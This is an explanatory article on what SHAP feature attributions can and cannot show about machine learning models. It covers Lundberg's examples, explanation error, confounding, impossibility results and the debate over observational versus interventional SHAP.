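# Scott Lundberg on what SHAP feature attribution can and cannot reveal

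## What a SHAP value measures and what it leaves out

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine learning models. These models take a set of inputs, called features, and return a number. For example, a model might use an applicant's income and debts to estimate the probability that the applicant will have trouble repaying a loan. The most accurate models often combine thousands of decision trees or many layers of artificial neurons, and even their builders cannot tell by inspecting them why one applicant received a higher risk estimate than another. For each prediction, SHAP gives every feature a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and an average one. Researchers call any such division of a prediction a feature attribution.

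Scott Lundberg published SHAP in 2017 with Su-In Lee, a professor at the University of Washington. Lundberg earned a doctorate there in 2019 and then joined Microsoft Research, according to the university's Allen School of computer science. Lundberg later worked on language models. *Selected Projects*, on Lundberg's website, lists Guidance, a software library for controlling language models' output, and contributions to Gemini during a past post at Google DeepMind. By July 2025 Lundberg was at Microsoft AI, according to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), which Lundberg co-wrote.

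### The definition

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a model in its own right, only a much simpler one. Theirs is a sum. Let z′ᵢ equal 1 when feature i has the value it takes in the case at hand, and 0 when that value is missing. With M features, the explanation is

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Here φ₀ is the expected output before any of the case's features are known, and φᵢ is the credit given to feature i. Six earlier methods share this form, including LIME, which fits a small linear model around a single prediction.

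Most models cannot run with a blank where a feature should be, so SHAP needs a stand-in. It takes one from background data, a set of examples that supply values for the missing features, and averages the model's output over them. Write v(S) for that average when only the features in the set S are known. (Whether the stand-in values should respect correlations with the known features is a separate choice, and a contested one.) The credit of feature i is then

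φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The first is the share of all M! possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. A SHAP value is therefore a feature's average added contribution over all orders of joining, which is the rule Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a game among players who contributed unequally.

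Lundberg and Lee use this rule because only the Shapley values satisfy three properties together. Local accuracy requires the credits and φ₀ to add up exactly to the model's output for the case. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the case to get zero credit. Consistency requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in a second model as in a first, no matter which other features are known, its credit in the second is not smaller.

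The most important property is consistency, which means that a feature's credit doesn't fall when the model changes to depend on it more. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows that the Saabas method, an older shortcut for decision trees, lacks this property. The method considers features in only one order, the order in which the tree splits on them. In a tree that computes a logical AND, every feature matters equally, yet the method gives features near the root less credit than features near the leaves. A feature's credit can even fall when the tree is changed to depend on it more.

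The theorem holds only "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning once the analyst has decided how to treat missing features. Two analysts who decide differently will each get a unique answer, and the two answers will disagree. Lundberg and colleagues can fairly call SHAP values "optimal" relative to a chosen v, but the theorem doesn't establish which v to choose.

Background data also matter because they set the comparison. Lundberg told the programming show Podcast.__init__ that an explanation always needs an alternative. Someone who blames a red light for being late, for example, is comparing it with a green light, not with taking a helicopter. Suppose Bob scores 520 on a loan application and Sue scores 600. With Sue as the background, SHAP divides the 80-point difference among the entries on the form. With the average applicant as the background, SHAP gives a different explanation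 of Bob's score, which is also correct.

### What it can reveal

In *Explainable Machine Learning with Shapley Values*, a talk at H2O World, a software company's conference, Lundberg uses the example of a loan applicant named John and a bank's model with five features. Before any of John's details are entered, the expected risk of repayment problems is 16%. Adding the fact that the bank could not verify his income, while averaging over the other features, raises the risk to 18.2%. His debt-to-income ratio of 30 raises it to 21%. A late payment ten months ago raises it further, the absence of recently opened accounts lowers it considerably, and 46 years of credit history bring it back up to the final 22%.

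When Lundberg entered the two facts in one order, John's long credit history raised his predicted risk and having opened no new accounts lowered it. When he reversed the order, the long history lowered the risk a little and the absence of new accounts made no difference. Both sets of figures correctly describe the same model. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, and any single order assigns their joint effect to one of them, depending on its position. Five features can be entered in 120 orders, and the SHAP value is a feature's average effect across all of them.

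In the averaged result, John's long credit history still raised his risk, although lenders usually welcome a long record. Lundberg plotted the SHAP value of credit history against its length for every applicant. Risk was high for short histories and fell as they lengthened, but this trend broke at about 35 to 40 years. John's history was past that point, at more than 500 months (over 41 years). The model was using long credit histories to identify people of retirement age.

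The SHAP plot showed where the break was, but age was not among the five features. Lundberg made the connection to age because he knew what four decades of credit imply about a borrower. The same plot would have meant very little if the column had been an unlabelled "feature 5". Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that people who do not know what their features mean will not get much from the method.

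The same arithmetic works on any number that a model produces, including the size of its errors, or loss. Lundberg and colleagues used this to monitor a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. They had records of 147,000 procedures with 2,185 features each, and they trained the model on the first year and treated the next three as a simulated deployment. To imitate a typical data-handling bug, they exchanged the labels of two operating rooms, numbers 6 and 13, in the last third of the records. The swap wasn't visible in the total loss, because the effect of a fault in two features out of 2,185 was too small to distinguish from ordinary noise. When they divided the loss among the features, the plot for room 6 clearly showed where the fault began.

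The planted bug was a weak test because the researchers knew which of the 2,185 plots to check. Two problems they hadn't planted are stronger evidence. The plot for general anaesthesia had a spike soon after deployment, which they traced to an unnoticed, temporary fault in the electronic records. The plot for atrial fibrillation drifted upwards over the years until the feature was making predictions worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure for that condition took. To rely on this method, a hospital would still need an automatic alarm covering thousands of plots. It would also need the true durations, because the loss that SHAP divides among the features can't be calculated without them.

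### What one number per feature hides

John might well ask the bank what he should change, but his SHAP values do not show that. For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If John's debt ratio were exactly average, its SHAP value would be zero, even if every point off the ratio would cut his risk. In the Podcast.__init__ interview, Lundberg distinguished how far someone is from typical, which SHAP reflects, from how steep the slope is where they are. Lundberg had taken part in a US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau hackathon on explaining credit decisions, and thought applicants should get both kinds of explanation.

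A deeper loss occurs inside the sum itself. Take two features that can each be 0 or 1, a case where both are 1, and a background where both are 0. Consider three models: AND, which outputs 1 only if both features are 1; OR, which outputs 1 if at least one is; and the plain average of the two. Under AND, the first feature to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1. Under OR, the first adds 1 and the second nothing. Under the average, each adds 1/2 whenever it arrives. Averaged over the two orders, every feature in every model gets a SHAP value of 1/2. The additive explanation is the same for all three, although the models behave quite differently when only one feature is on:

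| Features on | SHAP explanation | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Second only | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Lundberg calls this discrepancy explanation error. It measures how far the explanation departs from the real model over the perturbations under consideration, which here are the four on/off combinations. For the average, the error is zero on all four. For AND, the explanation is 1/2 too high on the two combinations with one input on and the other off, and for OR it is 1/2 too low on the same two.

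SHAP's method forces the errors into the middle rows. Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are also the solution to a weighted least-squares problem, a search for the sum that best fits the model over all on/off combinations. The weights are infinite for "everything off" and "everything on", so the fit must be perfect at both ends, and any error from what an additive formula cannot express falls on the combinations in between. Local accuracy, the property users see most easily, is therefore no evidence of a small explanation error, because the bars add up to the prediction however large that error is.

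In a sharper case from the 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide up a "sickness score" that is 5 when a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 when the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, measured against one with neither, SHAP gives each symptom +1. People's answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods, which Lundberg and Lee count in SHAP's favour. But a doctor who read "+1 for cough" might expect the score to fall to 1 once the cough cleared up, when it would actually rise to 5. The result is evidence that SHAP matches people's intuitions about fair credit, but not that the credit predicts how the model's output will change when an input changes.

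Lundberg advises anyone who explains high-stakes decisions to look at the standard deviation of the discrepancy and consider what the hidden share of the variation might conceal. In the toy example, this standard deviation is 1/4 for AND, compared with about 0.43 for the function's own output, so a good deal of the variation is hidden. It is also 1/4 for OR, so the check can show that there is hidden structure but not which kind.

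A small explanation error also does not make an explanation statistically certain. *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference*, a September 2026 news item from the German research centre RC Trust, points out that Shapley values alone do not show how certain an explanation is. It describes RuleSHAP, a prediction algorithm from Marjolein Fokkema and collaborators that measures the uncertainty of these values.

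### Interaction values, and simpler models

Lundberg and colleagues offer SHAP interaction values to tell AND from OR. These replace the list of credits with a square table. Each feature's own effect is on the diagonal, and each pair's joint effect is off the diagonal, split equally between the pair's two cells. With two features, the joint effect is v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither), which gives +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the average. The features' own effects are then 0 each for AND, 1 each for OR and 1/2 each for the average, so the three models have different tables.

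The researchers applied the table to a model of mortality risk built from the records of 14,407 Americans. Among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, that reading contributed between 0.2 and 0.6 to the model's risk score (a log hazard ratio). Interaction values showed that most of this spread was due to age, with the same reading raising predicted risk more in younger people. They also showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at about age 60, a pattern that had not been clear from ordinary SHAP values.

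SHAP interaction values cover only pairs of features. For an AND of three features, all of them on, SHAP gives each feature 1/3. The interaction formula gives each pair a joint effect of 1/2 and each feature an effect of its own of −1/6, although no feature in an AND ever lowers the output. If the table of these effects is used as a model, it predicts −1/6 with one feature on and 1/6 with two, but the correct output is 0 in both cases. Plain SHAP would predict 1/3 and 2/3, so the table is much more accurate, though not exact. Computation is also a limit. Tree models have a fast exact algorithm, but general-purpose sampling on the kidney-disease data in the same paper would have needed almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for the interactions.

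A model with no interactions avoids this difficulty, because its explanation error is zero. Lundberg recommends considering one, but warns that too simple a model causes other problems. The evidence is a simulation in which Lundberg and colleagues kept the real mortality features but generated the outcome from age and body mass index alone. They made the effect of body mass index more curved in each of eleven steps. As the curvature grew, boosted trees still relied only on age and body mass index, but a linear model began to place weight on irrelevant features, whose combined effects could imitate the curve. Its coefficients were easy to read but misleading.

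This counts against linear models more than against simple models in general. A generalized additive model, which gives each feature its own curve and adds the curves together, could fit the simulated outcome and would still have no explanation error. Lundberg praised work on such models in the same interview.

### From one prediction to the whole model

The explanations so far each cover a single case, but people often want to know which features a model relies on in general. The SHAP software has a bar plot for this, which averages each feature's absolute SHAP values across all cases and ranks the features by the result. The average combines how large an effect is with how common it is, so a feature that moves one prediction in a hundred by 10 gets the same bar as one that moves every prediction by 0.1. In the mortality model, blood protein had a short bar, even though a high level was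 among the most important factors in its predictions for a few people.

In *Summarize with Caution* (2021), Okeson, Caruana, Lundberg and five colleagues call these rankings "makeshift". They trained a model on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains came third in the usual ranking, with an average of 0.73, but were among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34%. Capital losses ranked eighth by average but second by range, the distance between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values, because a handful of people had extreme losses.

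The researchers then studied what developers do with such rankings. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten experienced users of interpretability tools. All ten used the averaged ranking somewhere in their work, and some knew its faults. Seven came back for a session of about an hour, four with the census model and three with a mortality model. Each saw a notebook with the standard bar plot, then a second notebook that added rankings by range, by "typical range" (5th to 95th percentile), and by how often a feature ranked in the top three. With each notebook, they described what the model had learned, explained it as if to an outsider, and planned how they would debug the model.

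Five of the seven participants looked for places where the rankings disagreed. One used the disagreement over capital gains to find outliers in the training data. Another investigated the top-three ranking and found a group of patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person. Participants also became less sure of their initial statements, as the researchers had hoped. Although the first notebook included plots of every feature's full distribution, most participants had based their account of the model on a few features at the top of the bar plot.

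The study had only seven participants, and all of them saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the new doubt may have come from looking at the model for longer. The study also did not score anyone's account for accuracy, so the doubtful participants may have understood the model better or may only have lost confidence. Participants most often complained about time. One research scientist said that people in industry are often too short of time to explore the other rankings and might easily skip them.

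## Explaining the model versus finding causes in the world

People who learn which features raise a prediction often want to act on those features, for example to keep more customers or reduce patient deaths. About four years into the SHAP project, Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that people usually train a model hoping to learn how the world works, but an explanation shows how their model works.

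He made the distinction by comparing SHAP to a clinical trial. In his account SHAP really does run a randomised controlled trial, but on the model's inputs and not on the world. The comparison is fairly exact. In a drug trial, researchers assign the drug at random so that the treated and untreated patients don't differ systematically in any other way. SHAP switches one input between the applicant's value and a background value, under many combinations of the other inputs, and records how the output changes. The analyst controls everything that enters the model, so only the switched input can explain the change. In the H2O World talk, Lundberg likewise called filling in John's loan form "a causal kind of intervention". (The comparison fits the version of SHAP that draws the unknown features independently of the known ones.)

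Lundberg illustrates what this trial misses with an example from hospital data. Doctors give a drug that lowers risk, but only to patients they are worried about. Suppose those patients have a 30% risk of dying without the drug and 20% with it, while other patients have a 5% risk. If every patient the doctors are worried about gets the drug, the records show a 20% risk among treated patients and 5% among untreated ones. A model trained on these records will add 15 points of risk for anyone who received the drug, although the drug cuts risk by 10 points. The model will predict well, because a prescription is a sign of a sicker patient, and SHAP will correctly report the increase. But anyone who used the model to find out how to lower patients' predicted risk would conclude that doctors should stop giving them the drug.

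### A simulated subscription business

Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and two Microsoft colleagues worked through a fuller example in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, written for SHAP's documentation. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of everything. The model received eight features: discount, advertising spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, interactions with the customer, sales calls and the state of the regional economy. How much each customer needed the product and how many bugs they ran into influenced renewal but were missing from the data.

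The researchers trained boosted trees to predict renewal and ranked the features by SHAP value. The top three were discount, ad spend and bugs reported, and all three are misleading guides to action.

Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, but adding bugs would not increase renewals. In the simulation's code, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one slightly lowers the chance. Customers who need the product more also use it more, so they encounter more bugs, and they report a larger share of them. Product need is a confounder, something that influences both a feature and the outcome and so creates a correlation that is not causal. It is a strong confounder, since a one standard deviation rise in need adds about 1.26 to the log-odds of renewal (the logarithm of the odds), while each bug encountered subtracts only 0.0175.

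The same hidden need makes discounts look harmful. Salespeople offer bigger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and those customers still leave more often, so the model associates big discounts with leaving. The true effect of discounts is small but positive. The largest discount, 50%, adds 0.175 to the log-odds that a customer stays, about a seventh of what a typical rise in need adds. A manager who used the SHAP plot to set discounts would cut them and lose customers.

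Ad spend has no effect in the code, and here the cause of the error is visible in the data. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and customers with a recent upgrade, and both usage and a recent upgrade raise renewal. The ad spend column therefore contains much of the information from two real causes. Because the training procedure favours simple models, the trees use that column instead of the other two. Dillon and colleagues consider this error sneakier than the one about bugs. The idea that advertising works sounds sensible, and a company might discover the mistake only after paying for the advertisements.

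The model's SHAP values for the economy closely follow its true effect. The simulation draws the economy independently of every other variable, measured or hidden, so the model can't use another feature in place of the economy, or the economy in place of another feature. SHAP's bar plot can group features that carry the same information, which helps an analyst check for this kind of independence. But discount and bugs reported also looked fairly independent of the other measured features, and only someone who knew how the sales team worked could have suspected a hidden cause.

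### Double machine learning

For ad spend, the researchers used double machine learning, a method that estimates a causal effect when the analyst has measured the confounders. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict ad spend from the possible confounders, and keep the part of ad spend that it fails to predict.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same confounders, and again keep the unpredicted part.
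3. Test whether the unpredicted part of ad spend predicts the unpredicted part of renewal.

If advertising worked, customers who saw more of it than their usage and upgrades would suggest should also renew more than expected. In the simulation they did not (P = 0.85), so the data gave no evidence of an effect. A high P-value can't prove that an effect is zero, but here that can be confirmed from the simulation's code.

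For discounts, the same procedure wrongly estimated a large negative effect. No measured feature fully captures product need, so some of it remains in the unpredicted parts of both discount and renewal and keeps them correlated. The company would have to measure need or find a source of randomness. It could offer discounts at random, or compare customers just above and just below a revenue threshold that determines who gets one.

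Adjusting for too many features causes a different error. Sales calls raise renewal partly by leading to further interactions with the customer. When the model has both features, much of the credit due to the calls goes to the interactions, and double machine learning would also miss the part of the effect that passes through them. The estimate improved when the researchers trained a model on sales calls alone. An analyst should adjust for a confounder but not for a consequence, and often can't tell from the data whether a feature is one or the other.

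The article describes SHAP as making a model's correlations transparent. This is slightly too generous, because a feature can receive credit without any correlation with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age. Age then gets a SHAP value although it is unrelated to the disease. Such a feature is called a suppressor. SHAP changes age while holding blood pressure fixed, so the prediction changes. In a real patient the two would change together, and in the simplest case the correction would exactly cancel the change in blood pressure, leaving the prediction unchanged.

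Haufe and colleagues conclude that SHAP and similar methods can't reliably identify targets for intervention or support scientific discovery. Their examples show that the error can occur even in the best possible model, but not how large it usually is.

### The most informative feature and the most useful change

A rejected loan applicant may care only about getting a better score, not about causes in the world. SHAP values don't show how to get one, as John's case illustrated, and Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that other tools suit that goal better. SHAP finds the most informative features, those whose absence would have changed the prediction most. The applicant needs the most actionable feature, one that is easy to change and has a large effect on the score. John's 46 years of credit history substantially affected the model's prediction, but he can't shorten them.

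Lundberg said that the "reason codes" US lenders give to people they turn down are also informative explanations. Such explanations can still expose a typing error or identity theft, or put pressure on a lender whose main reason is the applicant's taste in music. He recommended counterfactual methods for finding useful changes. These methods search for changes to the inputs that would alter the decision.

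Those methods still concern only the model. An applicant who closes a few accounts might get a better score without becoming more likely to repay the loan.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger limit, which also concerns only the model. It considers a user who sees the attributions for one case and wants to know whether the output will rise, fall or stay the same if one feature changes slightly.

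Their result covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP. Completeness is another name for local accuracy. Linearity requires that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also assumes that some of the background data lies outside the small range the user is asking about, and that the type of model is flexible enough to follow the pattern in question within that range while following other straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear models are not.

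Under these assumptions, any local behaviour can occur together with any attribution. One feature is enough to show why. Let the case have the value 5, and let half of the background examples have the value 0 and half the value 10. The SHAP value is then the output at 5 minus the average output at 0 and 10. Here are three models:

| Model | Output as the feature goes from 4 to 6 | Output at 5 | Output at 0 and 10 | SHAP value |
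|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises from 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| B | Falls from 2 to 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| C | Rises from 0 to 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

A and B have the same SHAP value but slope in opposite directions. A and C are identical near the case, but their SHAP values have opposite signs. So no rule for inferring the slope from the SHAP value is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip across all such models.

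When Lundberg separated informative features from actionable ones, he already accepted a limit on using SHAP to decide which way to move a feature. The theorem makes that limit precise, but it also covers whether the output is sensitive to a feature at all, which an engineer needs to know to check whether an X-ray model relies on a watermark. Lundberg recommends SHAP for this sort of debugging, including measuring how much a model depends on features with spurious correlations, so here Bilodeau and colleagues go well beyond his caution.

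The conflict is limited because the theorem applies to someone who has the attributions for only one case, and Lundberg often plots SHAP values for a whole dataset. For any model in the table, a plot over the full range would reproduce the model's curve, shifted by a constant, and the slope at 5 would be easy to see. He used this kind of plot to find the break in the effect of credit history. But interactions scatter the points and blur the curve, so these plots don't guarantee a correct reading either.

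A guarantee for all models is a strict standard, but Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the failures are rare in practice. They trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then moved features by up to 10% of their range. They recorded whether the output was higher when a feature was above or below its starting value, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP predicted these results little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler local methods, such as the gradient (the model's slope at the case), sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These results are weaker evidence about tree ensembles, which Lundberg uses in most of his examples and which the experiments did not include.

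As a remedy, they propose changing the input many times and looking at the output. If the model's output can't change too steeply, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect sensitivity to a group of ten features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a different impossibility proof and an objection that the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues assumes complex functions. But the functions in the table need only a few linear pieces.

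### How people read SHAP values

Researchers often ignore Lundberg's warning. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, found 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, 109 of them in leading journals. In 42% of the 150, researchers drew conclusions about the data, not just the model. Some claimed to have found which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests.

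To test such conclusions, Ragodos and colleagues simulated data in which the true relationships were linear. SHAP values often had the wrong sign or ranked the features wrongly, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. This is partly because, by definition, a feature with a positive effect gets a negative SHAP value whenever it is below average. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average helped but didn't remove the problem. The researchers were looking only for descriptive relationships, which is easier than finding causes.

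*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists three unsupported claims from published papers: that a feature caused a prediction to be positive, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its SHAP value, and that it matters more than another feature in the underlying phenomenon. Lundberg's trial on the model is not enough to justify the first claim, because in the OR example each input got a credit of 1/2 even though switching off either one alone does not change the output.

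Data scientists also make up reasons for what they see. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven of them explore an income model with either SHAP or a generalized additive model. The researchers tested for six common problems, and participants noticed 2.5 on average, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, one SHAP user approved of the model's higher predictions for widowed people because they are more likely to inherit assets, a reason that did not appear in the chart. Kaur and colleagues did not measure causal misreadings separately, so their study can't show how common such misreadings are.

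More recent work suggests that better charts alone will not solve the problem. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that sets credit card limits. Participants generally understood what an explanation contained, but when they wanted information it lacked, they often made up an answer without noticing. Further explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct the mistake. The researchers then built a chatbot that first tells users why the current explanation can't answer their question and then supplies one that can. In an online study with 316 people, it significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

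### Lundberg's own claims about the world

Some sentences in Lundberg's papers can be read in the way he later warned against. Lundberg and Lee wrote in 2017 that interpreting a model correctly "supports understanding of the process being modeled", which is a process in the world. In the paper on tree models, Lundberg and colleagues report mortality "risk factors in the general US population" and say that in medicine the patterns a model uncovers often matter more than its predictions. Because the rare, large effects in their plot always pointed towards higher risk, they also inferred that there are many ways to die abnormally early but few ways to live abnormally long.

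Most of this is compatible with the warning. A risk factor need only be associated with an outcome, and the paper often describes only the model, as when it calls early high blood pressure "more concerning to the model". The remark about ways to die goes beyond association, because an abnormal blood test may be a sign of a fatal illness rather than a cause of death. The researchers also take an interaction between white blood cells and blood urea nitrogen as support for the causal hypothesis that inflammation contributes to kidney decline, though they word it cautiously and cite earlier work.

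Boosted trees picked out the true causes in the paper's simulation with age and body mass index, but the data included both causes and had no hidden confounders. Medical records are more like the subscription data, because a doctor's worry may influence a prescription without being recorded.

Lundberg's early claims therefore hold if "understanding" means finding associations worth investigating. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this use, and Lundberg told Podcast.__init__ that he and his medical collaborators used explanations to inform follow-up experiments.

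### Causal Shapley values

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the attributions. Ordinary SHAP sets a feature and averages over the rest. A causal version can instead estimate what the model would output if someone set the feature in the world, which would also change the other features it affects. For example, more sales calls would bring more interactions, so the calls would get part of the credit that ordinary SHAP assigns to the interactions.

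This requires a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. *Causal SHAP* (2025) estimates one from the data with the PC algorithm, which infers causal links from patterns of statistical independence, and uses a second procedure to estimate the strength of those links. The method gave more accurate attributions in tests that included synthetic data with a known causal structure. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also uses a causal graph to correct Shapley values, and its main example is a suppressor like age in the blood pressure case.

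These methods would not have solved the subscription company's problem. The PC algorithm assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, and the company's data did not include product need. Even with a correct graph, ad spend would still get credit because the trained trees use that column. Setting it to a higher value raises the predicted chance of renewal, regardless of how advertising affects customers.

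## Correlated features and the choice of what to explain

SHAP has to run a model with some features unknown, and when features are correlated, it is unclear what values to fill in. Suppose a bank's model uses both the size of a loan and the monthly repayment. When SHAP treats the size as known and the repayment as unknown, it could fill in repayments from all applicants, including those with tiny loans, or only repayments that go with a loan of this size. Both choices give the same SHAP values if the features are independent, but they give different explanations of the same prediction if the features are correlated.

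### The two formulas

The two versions differ only in v(S), the expected output when the features in the set S are known. Here x_S denotes the case's own values of those features, and X_R denotes the remaining features, which vary at random.

Observational SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Interventional SHAP: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The observational formula averages the output over examples that match the case on the known features. The interventional formula sets the known features and draws the rest from all the background data. This breaks the correlations between known and unknown features but keeps those among the unknown features, because they are drawn jointly.

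*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), by Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, examines the difference using the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and explains its output when all three features equal 1. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. x₂ and x₃ have correlation r, and x₁ is independent of both.

For a linear model, the interventional value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so the three values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever r is. The observational values depend on r. If x₂ becomes known before x₃, it adds 2 and also raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to r, which adds 3r. If x₂ becomes known after x₃, its expected value is already r, so it adds only 2(1 − r). The observational value for x₂ is the average of the two, 2 + r/2, and the same steps give 3 − r/2 for x₃.

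Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and the two features have correlation r and both equal 1. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to r, while learning it second adds nothing. Observational SHAP averages these two contributions, so it assigns r/2 to x₂ even though the model never uses it.

| Model | Feature | Interventional | Observational | Observational at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
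| x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ | x₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | x₂ | 2 | 2 + r/2 | 2.4 |
| | x₃ | 3 | 3 − r/2 | 2.6 |
| x₁ only | x₁ | 1 | 1 − r/2 | 0.6 |
| | x₂ (unused) | 0 | r/2 | 0.4 |

### How Lundberg's position developed

In 2017 Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational formula. Because that formula is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming features are independent, which turns it into the interventional one. The calculation therefore differed from the definition whenever features were correlated.

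Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. They distinguished a feature of a person from the corresponding input to the program. The inputs cause the output, regardless of how the features affect one another in the world. An analyst should therefore measure an input's effect by setting it without changing the others, as the interventional formula does. They wrote the paper partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the observational formula.

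Lundberg seems to have agreed. In a GitHub discussion titled *TreeSHAP is not exact*, a commenter who is almost certainly Lundberg concedes that independence is never true in practice and "may seem like a terrible approximation", but says causal inference gives a separate reason for breaking the correlations. He regrets leaving this point out of the final 2017 paper. The comment follows a request for Lundberg by username, and its writer refers to the SHAP papers as their own work. It suggests that Lundberg had the causal argument early, although he used the independence assumption as his published justification in 2017.

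By 2020, Chen and colleagues were presenting the problem as a choice between two aims. They say attributions can be "true to the model", which calls for the interventional version, or "true to the data", which calls for the observational one. They think the application should decide, but they call the first aim the best choice for most uses of explainable AI, where people want to understand the model itself.

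The word "interventional" can still mislead because it can refer to two kinds of intervention. In a talk on causal Shapley values, Bucur (2025) uses E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] for an intervention in the world, where making more sales calls also increases interactions. Janzing and colleagues defend a formula with the same notation, but their intervention changes only the number that the program receives.

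### Mortality, loans and leukaemia

Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on three datasets, using only linear models. With health records from 25,535 Americans, they trained a model to predict death within five years, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index no credit, while observational SHAP gave it some because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features' relative importance fell. The researchers suggest that this could help detect bias, since a model may still depend indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers have removed. They add that a plain correlation analysis could also find the features that stand in for the removed one.

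For the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced as many as ten with their average values, one at a time from the top. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

This result was certain in advance because, in a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional SHAP value. No other ranking could have done better. The experiment illustrates what interventional values mean, but it is weak evidence that they help applicants, who can't set their age or credit history to the average.

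In the third experiment, either method could have performed better. The researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes' activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value. At each position in the ranking, observational SHAP had found more of the 40 true genes. It spread credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one.

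Interventional SHAP gave much the same result when applied to an elastic net, a linear regression that tends to share weight among correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to tune and train, whereas the observational calculation for the lasso took six hours on a laptop. A biologist with this problem would do better to change the model than the explanation method, at least when a linear model is adequate.

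The observational ranking also can't separate the 40 causes from genes that are merely correlated with them, since it credits both, but it produces a better list of candidates for laboratory tests. An explanation can be "true to the data" without identifying causes in the world. In the subscription simulation, observational SHAP would still have credited ad spend for being redundant with usage and upgrades.

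### Credit for unused features

Janzing and colleagues consider it plainly wrong to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make the same objection and illustrate it with a lasso they trained to predict diabetes progression from ten features of 442 patients. The lasso used only three of the features, but observational SHAP also gave credit to the other seven.

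SHAP can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use without contradicting its uniqueness theorem. The theorem's properties apply to v, and v changes when an unused feature becomes known, because that feature carries information about the ones the model uses. But someone checking a lending model for discrimination wants to know what the model itself uses. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor who sees credit assigned to a protected characteristic could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

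Chen and colleagues reply that giving unused features zero credit is right for a bank's model but wrong for the leukaemia data, where the lasso's choice among correlated genes is of no interest. This is a fair answer as long as readers know whether the credit they see is observational or interventional. An auditor could also compute both. If a protected characteristic gets observational credit but no interventional credit for any applicant, the model probably doesn't use that column, although it may use others that are proxies for it.

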